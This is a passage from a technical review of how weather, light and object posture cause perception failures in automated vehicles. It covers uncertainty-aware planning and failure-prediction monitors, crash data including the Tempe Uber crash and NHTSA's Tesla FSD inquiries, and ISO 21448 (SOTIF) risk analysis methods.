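
Peng and colleagues then ran hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real control hardware exchanges signals with a simulated car. The car travelled at 54 km/h towards a worker 30 metres ahead, who was walking in the same direction at 1 metre per second. At those speeds, the car would draw level with the worker in just over two seconds. The team compared the planner, which received detection results from the videos, with an otherwise similar planner that received only the class.

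| Detector output | Planner using class only | Planner using entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Person, then cone, high entropy | began to swerve, then returned to the lane centre | completed the swerve |
| Cone, then person, high entropy | did not swerve | completed the swerve |
| Person, high entropy | completed the swerve | swerved earlier and further |
| Person, low entropy | completed the swerve | behaved similarly |

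The first two cases show that the warning can prevent a dangerous manoeuvre after a wrong classification, but the entropy was high whenever the class was wrong. If all five networks had classified the worker as a cone with high confidence, both planners would have given the worker the small field meant for a cone. Both would have driven on if all five networks had missed the worker.

More caution may also make the car swerve around an object that isn't there, because a ghost detection with high entropy gets the largest field. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the planner will be too cautious if the detector often outputs high entropy, and they had not tested the complete system on the road. Speed was less of a problem, since the ensemble processed about 30 camera frames a second on a test vehicle's computer.

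In their 2026 lidar study, Patel and Jung use ensemble uncertainty in the opposite way, rejecting detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold before they reach the planner. This removes false detections but can also discard real cars. Uncertainty alone cannot determine whether a planner should avoid or ignore a doubtful object, because that depends on which error is more dangerous in the situation.

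### Monitors trained to predict missed objects

A separate monitor network can learn to predict when a detector will miss something, even if the detector outputs no boxes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained such a monitor for YOLOv8. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. It learns to make the two sets of features match when the detector finds everyone and diverge when the detector misses someone.

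On 2,693 test photographs from COCO, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs the monitor accepted as safe, the detector found 84.5%. Three methods that look for unfamiliar inputs raised the share of people found only to between 65% and 66%, which suggests unfamiliarity poorly predicts whether a detector will miss someone.

The advantage was much smaller in bad weather. On photographs with rain, snow or fog, the detector found 71.4% of the people in images the new monitor accepted, compared with 67% to 68% in images the same three methods accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues had set the monitor's threshold on ordinary photographs to flag 5% of the safe ones, and left it unchanged for the weather images.

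This kind of monitor improves recall by rejecting images, not by finding more people. It may reject many crowded scenes because the detector is likely to miss somebody in them. A car cannot skip a crowded street, so it would have to slow down whenever the monitor rejected a frame. Even in the accepted photographs, the detector missed about one person in six.

*TRIM* (2026) applies a similar idea to lidar. Its monitor summarises each channel of a detector's internal activity with five statistics and tracks them over several frames. On nuScenes, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used a single frame. Using several frames can help because a pedestrian the detector found a moment ago is unlikely to have vanished.

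### Vision-language models as a second opinion

A model with very different training might find an object that every member of an ensemble misses. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*, gave PeSOTIF's images to ten vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the class and position of each object. They drew rulers along the edges of each image to help the models state coordinates.

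The best model, Gemini 3, reached an mAP50 of 0.695, compared with 0.459 for a single YOLOv5 network. Without the rulers, its score fell to 0.525. In natural bad weather, the leading models' recall exceeded YOLOv5's by more than 25%, but a newer specialised detector, RT-DETRv4, nearly matched them. Much of the apparent advantage of vision-language models may therefore come from comparing them with an old detector. PeSOTIF has also been public since 2022, so the commercial models may have been trained on some of its images.

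Zhou and colleagues consider such models too slow for real-time detection and propose using them as a "safety validator" alongside a conventional detector. But their experiment measured only how well the models detect objects. A test of a validator would count how often it found objects that the faster detector missed and how often it raised a false alarm.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models to describe the risk in words. Their DriveSOTIF dataset uses images from PeSOTIF, and commercial language models wrote the 5,570 questions and ten answers to each. Sometimes the ten draft answers were evenly split on whether an object was present. Automated checks and a human review removed many such errors, but Huang and colleagues warn that some may remain and that the fine-tuned models may have learned them.

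The test cannot measure how often the models raise false alarms. Every image comes from a collection of difficult scenes, and the standard prompt is to identify the risks, so a model that always reports a risk would rarely be wrong. A useful test of false alarms would include many uneventful scenes and a question about whether the car needs to do anything.

Two dashcam scenes from China show that such warnings can be useful but are limited. In a night scene with glare, the fine-tuned model produced a warning that the car might miss vehicles or pedestrians and a recommendation to slow down. The advice was sensible, but a simple brightness check on the image could also trigger it. In the scene with the child in the flattened box, the model identified the scene as difficult, listing boxes, a bicycle and a cluttered street, but it omitted the child, who was the danger.

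### Belief and plausibility for lidar

An ensemble represents uncertainty as a single probability, such as 0.5, which can mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting evidence support a set of outcomes without being divided among them. The belief in an outcome is the sum of the evidence that supports it specifically, while its plausibility also includes any evidence that does not contradict it.

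In their 2025 study of a car about to overtake a cyclist in rain and fog, Patel and Jung use four outcomes: a detected cyclist, a detected truck, a missed object and a ghost. Suppose one source of evidence gives 0.6 to "cyclist" and leaves 0.4 open among all four outcomes. A second gives 0.5 to "missed object" and leaves 0.5 open. Multiplying the two assignments gives:

- cyclist: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
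- missed object: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- open: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- contradictory: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

The original rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest, which raises the belief in "cyclist" to 0.43. Patel and Jung instead use Yager's rule, which adds the contradictory part to the open part. The belief in "cyclist" is then 0.30 and its plausibility is 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. A planner can see from the wide gap between these values that the sources conflict, which 0.43 alone would partly hide.

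Patel and Jung use this gap to rate the impact of each source of uncertainty. The gap measures how inconclusive the evidence is, not how much harm a condition does. If dense fog were certain to hide the cyclist, the belief and plausibility of "missed object" would both be 1, the gap would be zero, and fog would count as low impact. Their ratings of high impact for rain intensity and low impact for fog density therefore need not contradict the physics of lidar, even though dense fog removes far more of the echo than heavy rain does.

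The study's second analysis measures how much belief and plausibility vary between conditions. Lidar signal scattering is one of the two strongest influences in this analysis but is rated as low impact in the first, so engineers who set priorities from the first analysis alone could overlook it.

Patel and Jung derive the evidence values from simulation and acknowledge that assigning them involves subjective judgement. Their analysis is also static, so it can help engineers compare risks during design but does not produce warnings on the road. A live version would have to assign new values in every frame, and if the lidar has missed the cyclist, the frame may contain no evidence that anyone is there.

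## Crashes and crash statistics from vehicles on the road

A crash on a public road involves the vehicle's sensors, networks, planner and brakes, and usually a driver who was supposed to step in. Crash records can therefore show harm, which image datasets cannot, but they seldom contain enough information to trace it to a detection error. Crash counts alone also do not show how dangerous rain, fog or darkness is for an automated car.

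### Automated and human-driven crashes compared

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. A matched case-control study compares each case with controls that are similar in chosen respects, so those respects cannot explain the differences. The odds of a crash were lower for vehicles with automated driving systems than for human drivers in most similar scenarios, but they were 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times higher during turns.

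The result for dawn and dusk fits the known effects of a low sun on cameras. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that shadows, reflections and changing light may confuse the sensors. But their data contain only crashes, so the odds ratio compares the mix of crashes in two groups and does not measure the risk per kilometre.

Suppose 10 of 100 crashes of automated cars happen at dawn or dusk, compared with 2 of 100 crashes of human-driven cars. The odds ratio is (10/90)/(2/98), or 5.4. The same ratio would arise without any extra risk per kilometre if automated cars did 10% of their driving at those hours and human drivers did only 2%. Such a difference is quite possible because companies choose when to run their test cars.

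Crash records also include collisions in which the automated car detected everything correctly, such as when it stops for a pedestrian and the driver behind runs into it.

### Kilometres driven in rain, fog and darkness

Calculating the crash risk in fog requires both the number of crashes in fog and the distance driven in fog. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes, five of them in fog. If 1% of its kilometres were in fog, the crash rate in fog was about five times the rate elsewhere, but if 10% were, it was about half the rate elsewhere.

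In the United States, the Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The reports include light and weather conditions, but not the distance the fleet has driven in each. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes of Teslas with driver assistance in July 2026, the highest monthly total so far, of which four were fatal. Without the distance driven that month, it is unclear whether the record reflects greater use of the system, a higher crash rate or both.

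Tesla publishes large mileage figures, but not the ones needed here. According to a company post quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 10 billion kilometres a month. That works out to one of Lambert's crashes for every 43 million kilometres, but the rate is meaningless because the distance includes manual driving worldwide, while the crashes are only those with driver assistance in the United States.

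The crash count may also be too low. In a letter about Tesla's data, Senator Markey's office argues that Tesla's automated reporting system may miss crashes severe enough to destroy a car's communication equipment. The data would then omit some of the worst crashes, though the letter does not establish how many.

Robotaxi companies know how far their cars drive without a human at the wheel, so their crash rates per mile can be calculated. Kusano and colleagues (2025), writing for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles (about 91 million kilometres) with those of human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that injured a pedestrian were 92% less frequent for Waymo's cars. The study groups results by type of crash, not by light or weather. The cars drove in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so the study contains almost no evidence about snow.

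Even 91 million kilometres of driving can include very little in a rare condition. If 0.5% of it were in dense fog, that would be about 450,000 kilometres. If no crashes occurred over that distance, the usual 95% upper limit on the crash rate would be 3/450,000, or one per 150,000 kilometres, so the true rate in fog could still be far too high for a robotaxi.

Even records of the distance driven in each type of weather would not show how much bad weather raises crash risk, because drivers and companies choose when to use automation. A careful driver may switch off driver assistance as soon as fog appears, and a robotaxi company can suspend its service in a storm. The distance recorded in fog and rain would therefore come mostly from milder conditions.

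### Pedestrian braking on unlit roads

Researchers can partly make up for missing data on distance driven by using another type of crash as a measure of exposure. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Cicchino of IIHS compared cars with and without pedestrian emergency braking. One of her methods compared the number of pedestrian crashes in each group with the number of crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. A car's chance of being hit from behind depends on how much it is driven, but very little on whether it can detect a pedestrian.

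Suppose cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it have 73. The estimated reduction is 27%, and it can be calculated without knowing how far either group drove. Comparing only crashes on unlit roads at night gives a separate estimate for those conditions.

Cicchino found that the system reduced pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27% overall. The reduction was about a third in daylight and on lit roads, but she found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting. This is the best evidence from ordinary traffic that poor light weakens pedestrian detection enough to affect safety. It is consistent with the track tests, in which cars that braked by day failed to brake at night.

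A car that brakes automatically may be hit from behind slightly more often, which would enlarge the comparison group and make the system look more effective. This bias cannot explain the lack of benefit in darkness, since it would raise the estimated benefit. The cars in the study are also several years old, and newer cars do better in night track tests. Like the track tests, crash data cannot separate sensor degradation from limited network capacity or late braking.

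### Takeovers in California

California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report takeovers, also called disengagements, in which the safety driver or the system ends automated driving. Peng and colleagues cite the reports for 2020, which list 3,695 takeovers, and attribute 90.31% of them to SOTIF issues in the software. They divide these further, and the percentages imply the following counts:

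| Source of the problem | Share of SOTIF takeovers | Takeovers, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 13.94% | 465 |
| Prediction of others' motion | 3.30% | 110 |
| Planning | 35.23% | 1,176 |
| Other or unspecified | 47.53% | 1,586 |

Perception accounts for about one takeover in eight and planning for about one in three. Takeover records can understate perception failures, though, so these shares do not show that perception is the smaller danger. A safety driver can see a car swerve for no reason and take over, but may not notice that the detector missed a pedestrian on the pavement if the car passes safely. A company may also record a planning problem when the planner's output is strange because the detector lost an object.

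The division also depends on short descriptions that the companies wrote themselves. Nearly half of the SOTIF takeovers fall outside the three named groups, so the division would change noticeably if even a modest number of those were perception errors. The published shares do not separate rain, fog or night from clear days.

A few companies account for most of the takeovers. In the 2020 reports, Waymo and Cruise drove about 70% of the distance but had only 48 of the 3,695 takeovers. Almost all the others came from companies that drove much less, often with less mature systems and perhaps with stricter instructions for their safety drivers. The percentages therefore mainly describe those systems' problems in situations where a person thought it worth taking over.

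### Tempe, 2018

Investigations of individual crashes can recover what the statistics leave out, especially what the car had detected before the crash. The most detailed public record of this kind concerns a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car with a safety driver on board hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

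The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. Its radar registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar 5.2 seconds before. The system then changed its mind about what she was several times:

| Seconds before impact | Assigned class | Predicted motion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | along the next lane, or stationary |
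| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

Whenever the software changed how it classified her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It treated an object classed as "other" with no history as stationary, and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow a lane. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than 4 metres in three seconds, so her past positions would have shown that she was crossing, whatever her class. The system never classed her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

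Darkness alone does not explain the death, because the radar and lidar had both registered her in time for the car to stop. At 70 km/h, the car travelled about 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds, and with the system's braking limit of 7 m/s² it could have stopped in about 27 metres. Darkness may still have made it harder for the camera to help classify her, but a brighter road would not have corrected how the software handled a change of class.

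In SOTIF terms, the trigger was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The insufficiency is harder to attribute to a single source. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the decision-making system, which did not allow for jaywalking or cope with fluctuating perception results. But the fluctuating classes came from perception, and the specification did not provide for people away from crosswalks. The crash required several weaknesses to combine, which ISO 21448 calls a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

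The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent braking for false alarms. Immediate braking at the system's limit would not have stopped the car in time, but a simple calculation suggests it would have cut the speed at which the car hit her from about 63 km/h to roughly 25 km/h.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that an existing system could have compensated for the error.

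The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. She was the last safeguard, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and driver supervision among the contributing factors. Classifying the crash as a perception failure would therefore leave out most of what the investigators found.

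### An overturned lorry in Taiwan, 2020

On the morning of 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into the roof of an overturned lorry on a motorway near Chiayi in Taiwan. The driver was not seriously hurt. The crash is often cited as an example of a network failing on an unusual posture, and the scene fits that description well, since the lorry was large and white and lay in daylight with its roof facing the approaching traffic. But there is much less public evidence about this crash than about the one in Tempe.

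| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The car hit the overturned lorry in daylight | traffic-camera footage |
| Heavy braking came only shortly before impact | smoke from the tyres in the footage |
| Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance, was on | the driver's reported statement to police |
| The detector missed or misclassified the lorry | inferred from the car's failure to slow earlier |
| The lorry's posture caused the detection error | inferred from its appearance |

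Peng and colleagues attribute the crash to "the perceptual system's performance limitations", but they cover it in half a sentence and cite no source. Without the car's logs, other explanations remain possible. The white roof may have contrasted too little with its surroundings for the camera to pick it out. The Model 3 of that time also had a radar, but its software may have filtered out the lorry's echo because the lorry was stationary. Or the detector may have reported an obstacle that the planner ignored.

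These explanations need different remedies. More training images of overturned lorries would help in the first two cases only to the extent that the network caused the failure, and would not help at all if the planner ignored a correct detection. The experiments with rotated vehicles make it plausible that the network erred because of the lorry's posture, but they cannot show that this happened in this crash.

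In Florida in 2016, a Tesla drove into the side of a white lorry crossing its path. Peng and colleagues attribute the crash to a failure to distinguish the lorry from the bright sky. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect, noting that emergency braking systems of that period were designed to prevent rear-end collisions and could not be relied on for vehicles crossing the road. The failure to brake was therefore partly a limit of what the system was designed to do.

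### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. It detects its surroundings with cameras alone. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million Teslas. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four of the cars had crashed with FSD on after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

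On 18 March 2026, NHTSA replaced the evaluation with an engineering analysis, EA26002. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer model years, and nine crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The pedestrian's death remains the only fatality in those crashes. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

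KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, and that it may close the analysis without seeking one. The 3.2 million vehicles are those equipped with FSD, not those found to have a defect.

NHTSA is investigating Tesla's degradation-detection system, rather than the broader question of how well the cameras see in fog. Tesla added this software when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. It is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver, but it allegedly fails to notice poor visibility or to give an adequate warning.

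The crashes therefore involve two possible insufficiencies, both triggered when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images. The object detector may lose an object, and the degradation detector may miss the poor visibility or recognise it too late. NHTSA reports that in the additional crashes revealed by Tesla's responses, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A good warning might still have prevented some of these crashes by getting the driver to take over.

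That warning must also come early enough for the driver to act. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 106 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 3.8 seconds at its original speed, so a warning two seconds before impact would be too late for a full stop. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

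### Three crashes out of nine

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. In its own analysis, Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

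Tesla estimated that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts in time. The other six crashes matter more for a SOTIF analysis because Tesla estimated that the update would have made no difference to them. Nine crashes are too few to establish a success rate. If they were a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 70%.

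The list contains only crashes, so it is also not a random sample. It omits every occasion when the software gave a timely warning and no crash followed. NHTSA adds that limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes and may have led to under-reporting. The numbers of successful and missed warnings are both unknown.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Using the sensor's raw measurements could preserve differences in brightness that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not restore detail in pixels that are already saturated. Tesla's public statements do not include the measurements needed to judge how often pixels saturate.

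### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, several of them for evidence that the crash reports lack. NHTSA asked for the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognize an obscured view after it first appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

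For two versions of the degradation detector, NHTSA asks how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust, and how often the software was right or wrong, both when it reported degradation and when it did not. The detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate on Tesla's own data could be calculated from these figures. The figures could also help separate the two causes of failure, because a detector trained on very few foggy images has an obvious gap in its training, while one trained on many may be limited by what the cameras record.

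In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. One of NHTSA's requests asks for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. The alert's design matters because even a perfect degradation detector would achieve little if drivers overlooked its alert.

Drivers may also be poorly prepared to take over. In a 2025 message to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, warned that a function that would recommend FSD to drivers who might be too drowsy to supervise it could encourage drivers to rely on the system too much. If the cameras failed in glare or fog, a drowsy driver would have to recognise a hazard and brake within a few seconds. Topka's message concerns a foreseeable risk and is not evidence that drowsiness played a part in any of the nine crashes.

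NHTSA gives less attention to ordinary rain and darkness. It defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle "cannot clear", and a footnote explains that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. This definition is practical for an investigation into warnings, but the track tests showed that a camera can miss a dark coat in the beam of working headlights, so the list might omit a crash of that kind.

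NHTSA also asks for Tesla's monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and driving mode, such as FSD or manual driving. These figures would allow crash rates to be calculated for FSD as a whole, but they would not show the distance driven in fog or glare because NHTSA does not ask for mileage by weather or light.

Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the list of crashes, the tests related to the alleged defect and the details of photon counting (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The mileage and the detection distances were still due on 12 August. The extension appears to be the latest public step, and no public version of Tesla's answers has been found.

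Much of the evidence may remain confidential. In December 2024, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of the company's first reply. A later reply is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Confidentiality is common in such investigations and does not imply that the answers are unfavourable, but it prevents outsiders from checking Tesla's estimate of three crashes out of nine.

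### Braking for no apparent reason

On the same day as the July letter, NHTSA closed an inquiry into the opposite kind of error, in which drivers reported that their cars slowed down unexpectedly. The inquiry covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars and opened in 2022, after 300 reports. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard and a substantial fall in incidents. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and the number of reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

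NHTSA found that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. This is evidence that this kind of slowing is not a serious danger in these cars, but it does not show that an unnecessary hard stop would be equally harmless.

The inquiry provides little evidence of how often the detectors reported objects that were not there. A car may slow unexpectedly because of a ghost detection, but also because of a wrong speed limit in its map or a planner that overreacts to a real lorry in the next lane. A driver may never notice a ghost detection that the planner ignores, or may not report a slight slowing. The reports therefore record complaints about the car's behaviour, and their number depends on how many owners still bother to complain.

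If complaints fall because the confidence threshold was raised, the detector is also more likely to miss objects. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and for each change's effect on missed detections. That answer is one of eight due by the September deadline.

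## How a SOTIF analysis weighs this evidence

A manufacturer has to judge the risk before it sells a car, so it cannot wait for crash investigations to show what goes wrong. It must rely on physics, track tests, datasets and experiments, each of which covers only part of the problem. ISO 21448 sets out the order in which engineers should use this evidence and leaves them to justify how much risk is acceptable.

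### The steps of the analysis

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard clause by clause. The last column of the table adds the evidence that fits each step.

| Clause | Task | Useful evidence on weather, light and posture |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | identify hazards, set acceptance criteria | crash statistics |
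| 7 | find insufficiencies and triggering conditions, judge the system's response | sensor physics, posture experiments, crash investigations |
| 8 | change the function if the response is not acceptable | retraining tests, sensor comparisons |
| 9 | plan the tests | estimates of how often each condition occurs |
| 10 | test known hazardous scenarios | track tests, fog chambers, recorded bad weather |
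| 11 | search for unknown hazardous scenarios | long drives, broad simulation |
| 12 | decide whether to recommend release | all of the above |
| 13 | monitor the function in operation | crash reports, takeovers, fleet data |

A SOTIF analysis starts with hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as braking when nothing is in the way. Engineers may set a behaviour aside only if every hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless. For every other behaviour, they define an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. ISO's example is one accident per given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. To argue that the criterion is met, engineers use a value called a validation target, such as the length of an endurance run with no hazardous behaviour.

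A performance target applies to a single element, for example a limit on how often a detector reports objects that aren't there. The link between these targets and the vehicle's risk criterion is weak. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that, for Level 3 and above, the standard suggests breaking the risk criterion down to component performance but doesn't explain clearly how to do it. An mAP of 0.68 therefore can't be used in the safety argument until someone works out how it relates to crashes.

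### Finding triggers with an ontology

Xing and colleagues built two ontologies, which are structured lists of kinds of things, their properties and the relations between them. One covers things in traffic that may disturb perception, and the other covers the stages of perception. Engineers pair a property from the first, such as the surface material of an obstacle, with a stage from the second, such as the reflection of a laser pulse. They assume the worst plausible value of the property and note its effect. They then rate the probability and criticality of each resulting trigger on separate four-step scales.

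The team applied the method to an automated road sweeper that uses a camera to recognise pedestrians and cyclists and two lidars to detect kerbs and other obstacles. Seven sources of trouble, among them rain, litter and pedestrians, yielded 87 potential triggers. The team tested 20 on a campus road, and eight of them led to a near collision or other risky behaviour. Here are some of the results:

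| Trigger | Stage assigned | What the sweeper did |
|---|---|---|
| Water droplets on the lidar | sensing | nearly hit the target; the safety driver intervened |
| Fallen leaves on the camera | sensing | kept driving and steered around the pedestrian |
| Low sun behind a pedestrian | sensing | steered around instead of waiting |
| Pedestrian squatting at the roadside | recognition | steered around instead of waiting |
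| Pedestrian sitting by the road | recognition | hesitated to brake |

When the camera failed to recognise the squatting pedestrian, the lidar still reported a static obstacle. The sweeper therefore steered around a person who might have stood up and walked into its path. The pedestrian was located correctly but misclassified, as with the worker mistaken for a cone. The leaves showed that the sweeper also had no effective way to check whether its camera was still usable.

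The results apply to one slow vehicle that did not combine its camera and lidar data. The method also makes the doubtful assumption that weather and light directly affect only the sensing stage. Panwar and colleagues' retraining test contradicts this, since training on fog recovered 89% of the performance lost in simulated dense fog. An engineer who trusted the ontology's label would look for a better sensor when more training data might recover most of the lost performance.

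### Finding triggers with a Bayesian network

An ontology produces candidates but no probabilities. A Bayesian network adds these, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021) used one to study missed detections by a lidar system. Two experts drew arrows from weather to road surface and illumination, from both of these to reflections, and from reflections to missed detections. They also drew arrows directly to missed detections from occlusion and truncation, where an object is partly hidden or cut off.

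The team estimated the probabilities by counting cases in about 20,000 data instances, mostly from motorways near Stuttgart. If 200 cars were largely hidden and the detector missed 60 of them, the table entry would be 0.3. They divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and filled in a separate network for each, which produced a map of miss rates.

Engineers can also run the network backwards by entering "missed" as the observation and calculating how probable each cause then is. In this dataset, heavy occlusion influenced misses more than daylight did.

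The network predicted misses with an accuracy of 72% to 76%, depending on which cause it received. This accuracy is hard to interpret without the overall miss rate, because if the lidar system missed a quarter of the objects, a program that always predicted "found" would also score 75%. Adee and colleagues write that recordings made one after another at the same places can inflate the accuracy, and that rare states such as tunnel lighting have too few examples for reliable entries.

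A cause that the experts never drew cannot appear in the results. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, therefore look for scenes that the network explains badly:

1. For each object in new recordings, look up the probability that the network gave to what actually happened.
2. Calculate the share of training examples that were at least as improbable. This is the p-value.
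3. Flag a scene if more than a chosen share of its objects, say 5%, have p-values of 5% or less.
4. Ask experts what the flagged scenes have in common, such as dense traffic.
5. Add that cause to the network and check whether it now leaves fewer scenes flagged.

Some flagged scenes will contain nothing new. The 5% rule flags a scene with 20 objects when at least two results are improbable. If the objects were independent, chance alone would flag about a quarter of such scenes. Annotation errors can also make a scene look improbable. The method therefore includes expert judgement, and the experts may reject a cause even when adding it improves the fit.

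Engineers can use simulation to search for scenarios that nobody has recorded. A program described in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates layouts for a simulator and flags a layout as an unknown hazardous scenario when the navigation software breaks a safety limit. The program represents triggers such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages as arrangements of objects, so it suits geometric hazards better than glare or fog, which depend on what the sensor records.

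### Weighting each condition by how often it occurs

Suppose 2% of a car's driving is in fog, where its detector misses 5% of pedestrians, and that it misses 0.1% in all other conditions. If pedestrians are equally common in both, 100,000 encounters give the following result:

| Condition | Encounters | Miss rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 0.1% | 98 |
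| All driving | 100,000 | 0.198% | 198 |

Fog accounts for about half of all misses. The overall miss rate of 0.198% looks good even though the detector is 50 times worse in fog. Fog's share of the misses also depends on how much of the driving takes place in it. That share would fall to 20% if fog made up only 0.5% of driving, and rise to more than 70% if it made up 5%. The same detector could therefore need different remedies in two cities with different amounts of fog.

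*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) builds this weighting into a template for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. The template starts with the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it among dangerous patterns of error, such as missing an oncoming car for several frames while waiting to turn left. For each pattern, it combines how often the driving situation arises, how often the error occurs and how often a crash follows. It then splits the error rate by perception condition, as in the table. The calculation excludes distant misses that never affect the car's behaviour, which addresses the complaint that ordinary detection scores ignore distance.

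The template requires miss rates per encounter, which most published experiments do not report. YOLO11m missed 64% of annotated persons in ACDC's night images, but that rate is calculated from single images and includes people at every distance. A planner may receive dozens of frames before a pedestrian is close, so entering 64% in the table would greatly overstate the danger. Exposure is just as hard to obtain, because crash databases and fleet reports rarely record kilometres driven in fog.

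A condition may also show no failures simply because little data was recorded in it. *CUBICS* (2026) keeps a separate estimate of failure probability for each driving situation and updates it as evidence arrives. In a test with a YOLO detector on BDD100K, this revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden.

### How many trials without a failure are enough

Suppose a test team shows a detector 299 pedestrians in dense fog, each in an independent trial, and it finds them all. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The team can therefore claim a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. For a limit p, the number of trials needed is

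n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

or roughly 3/p.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
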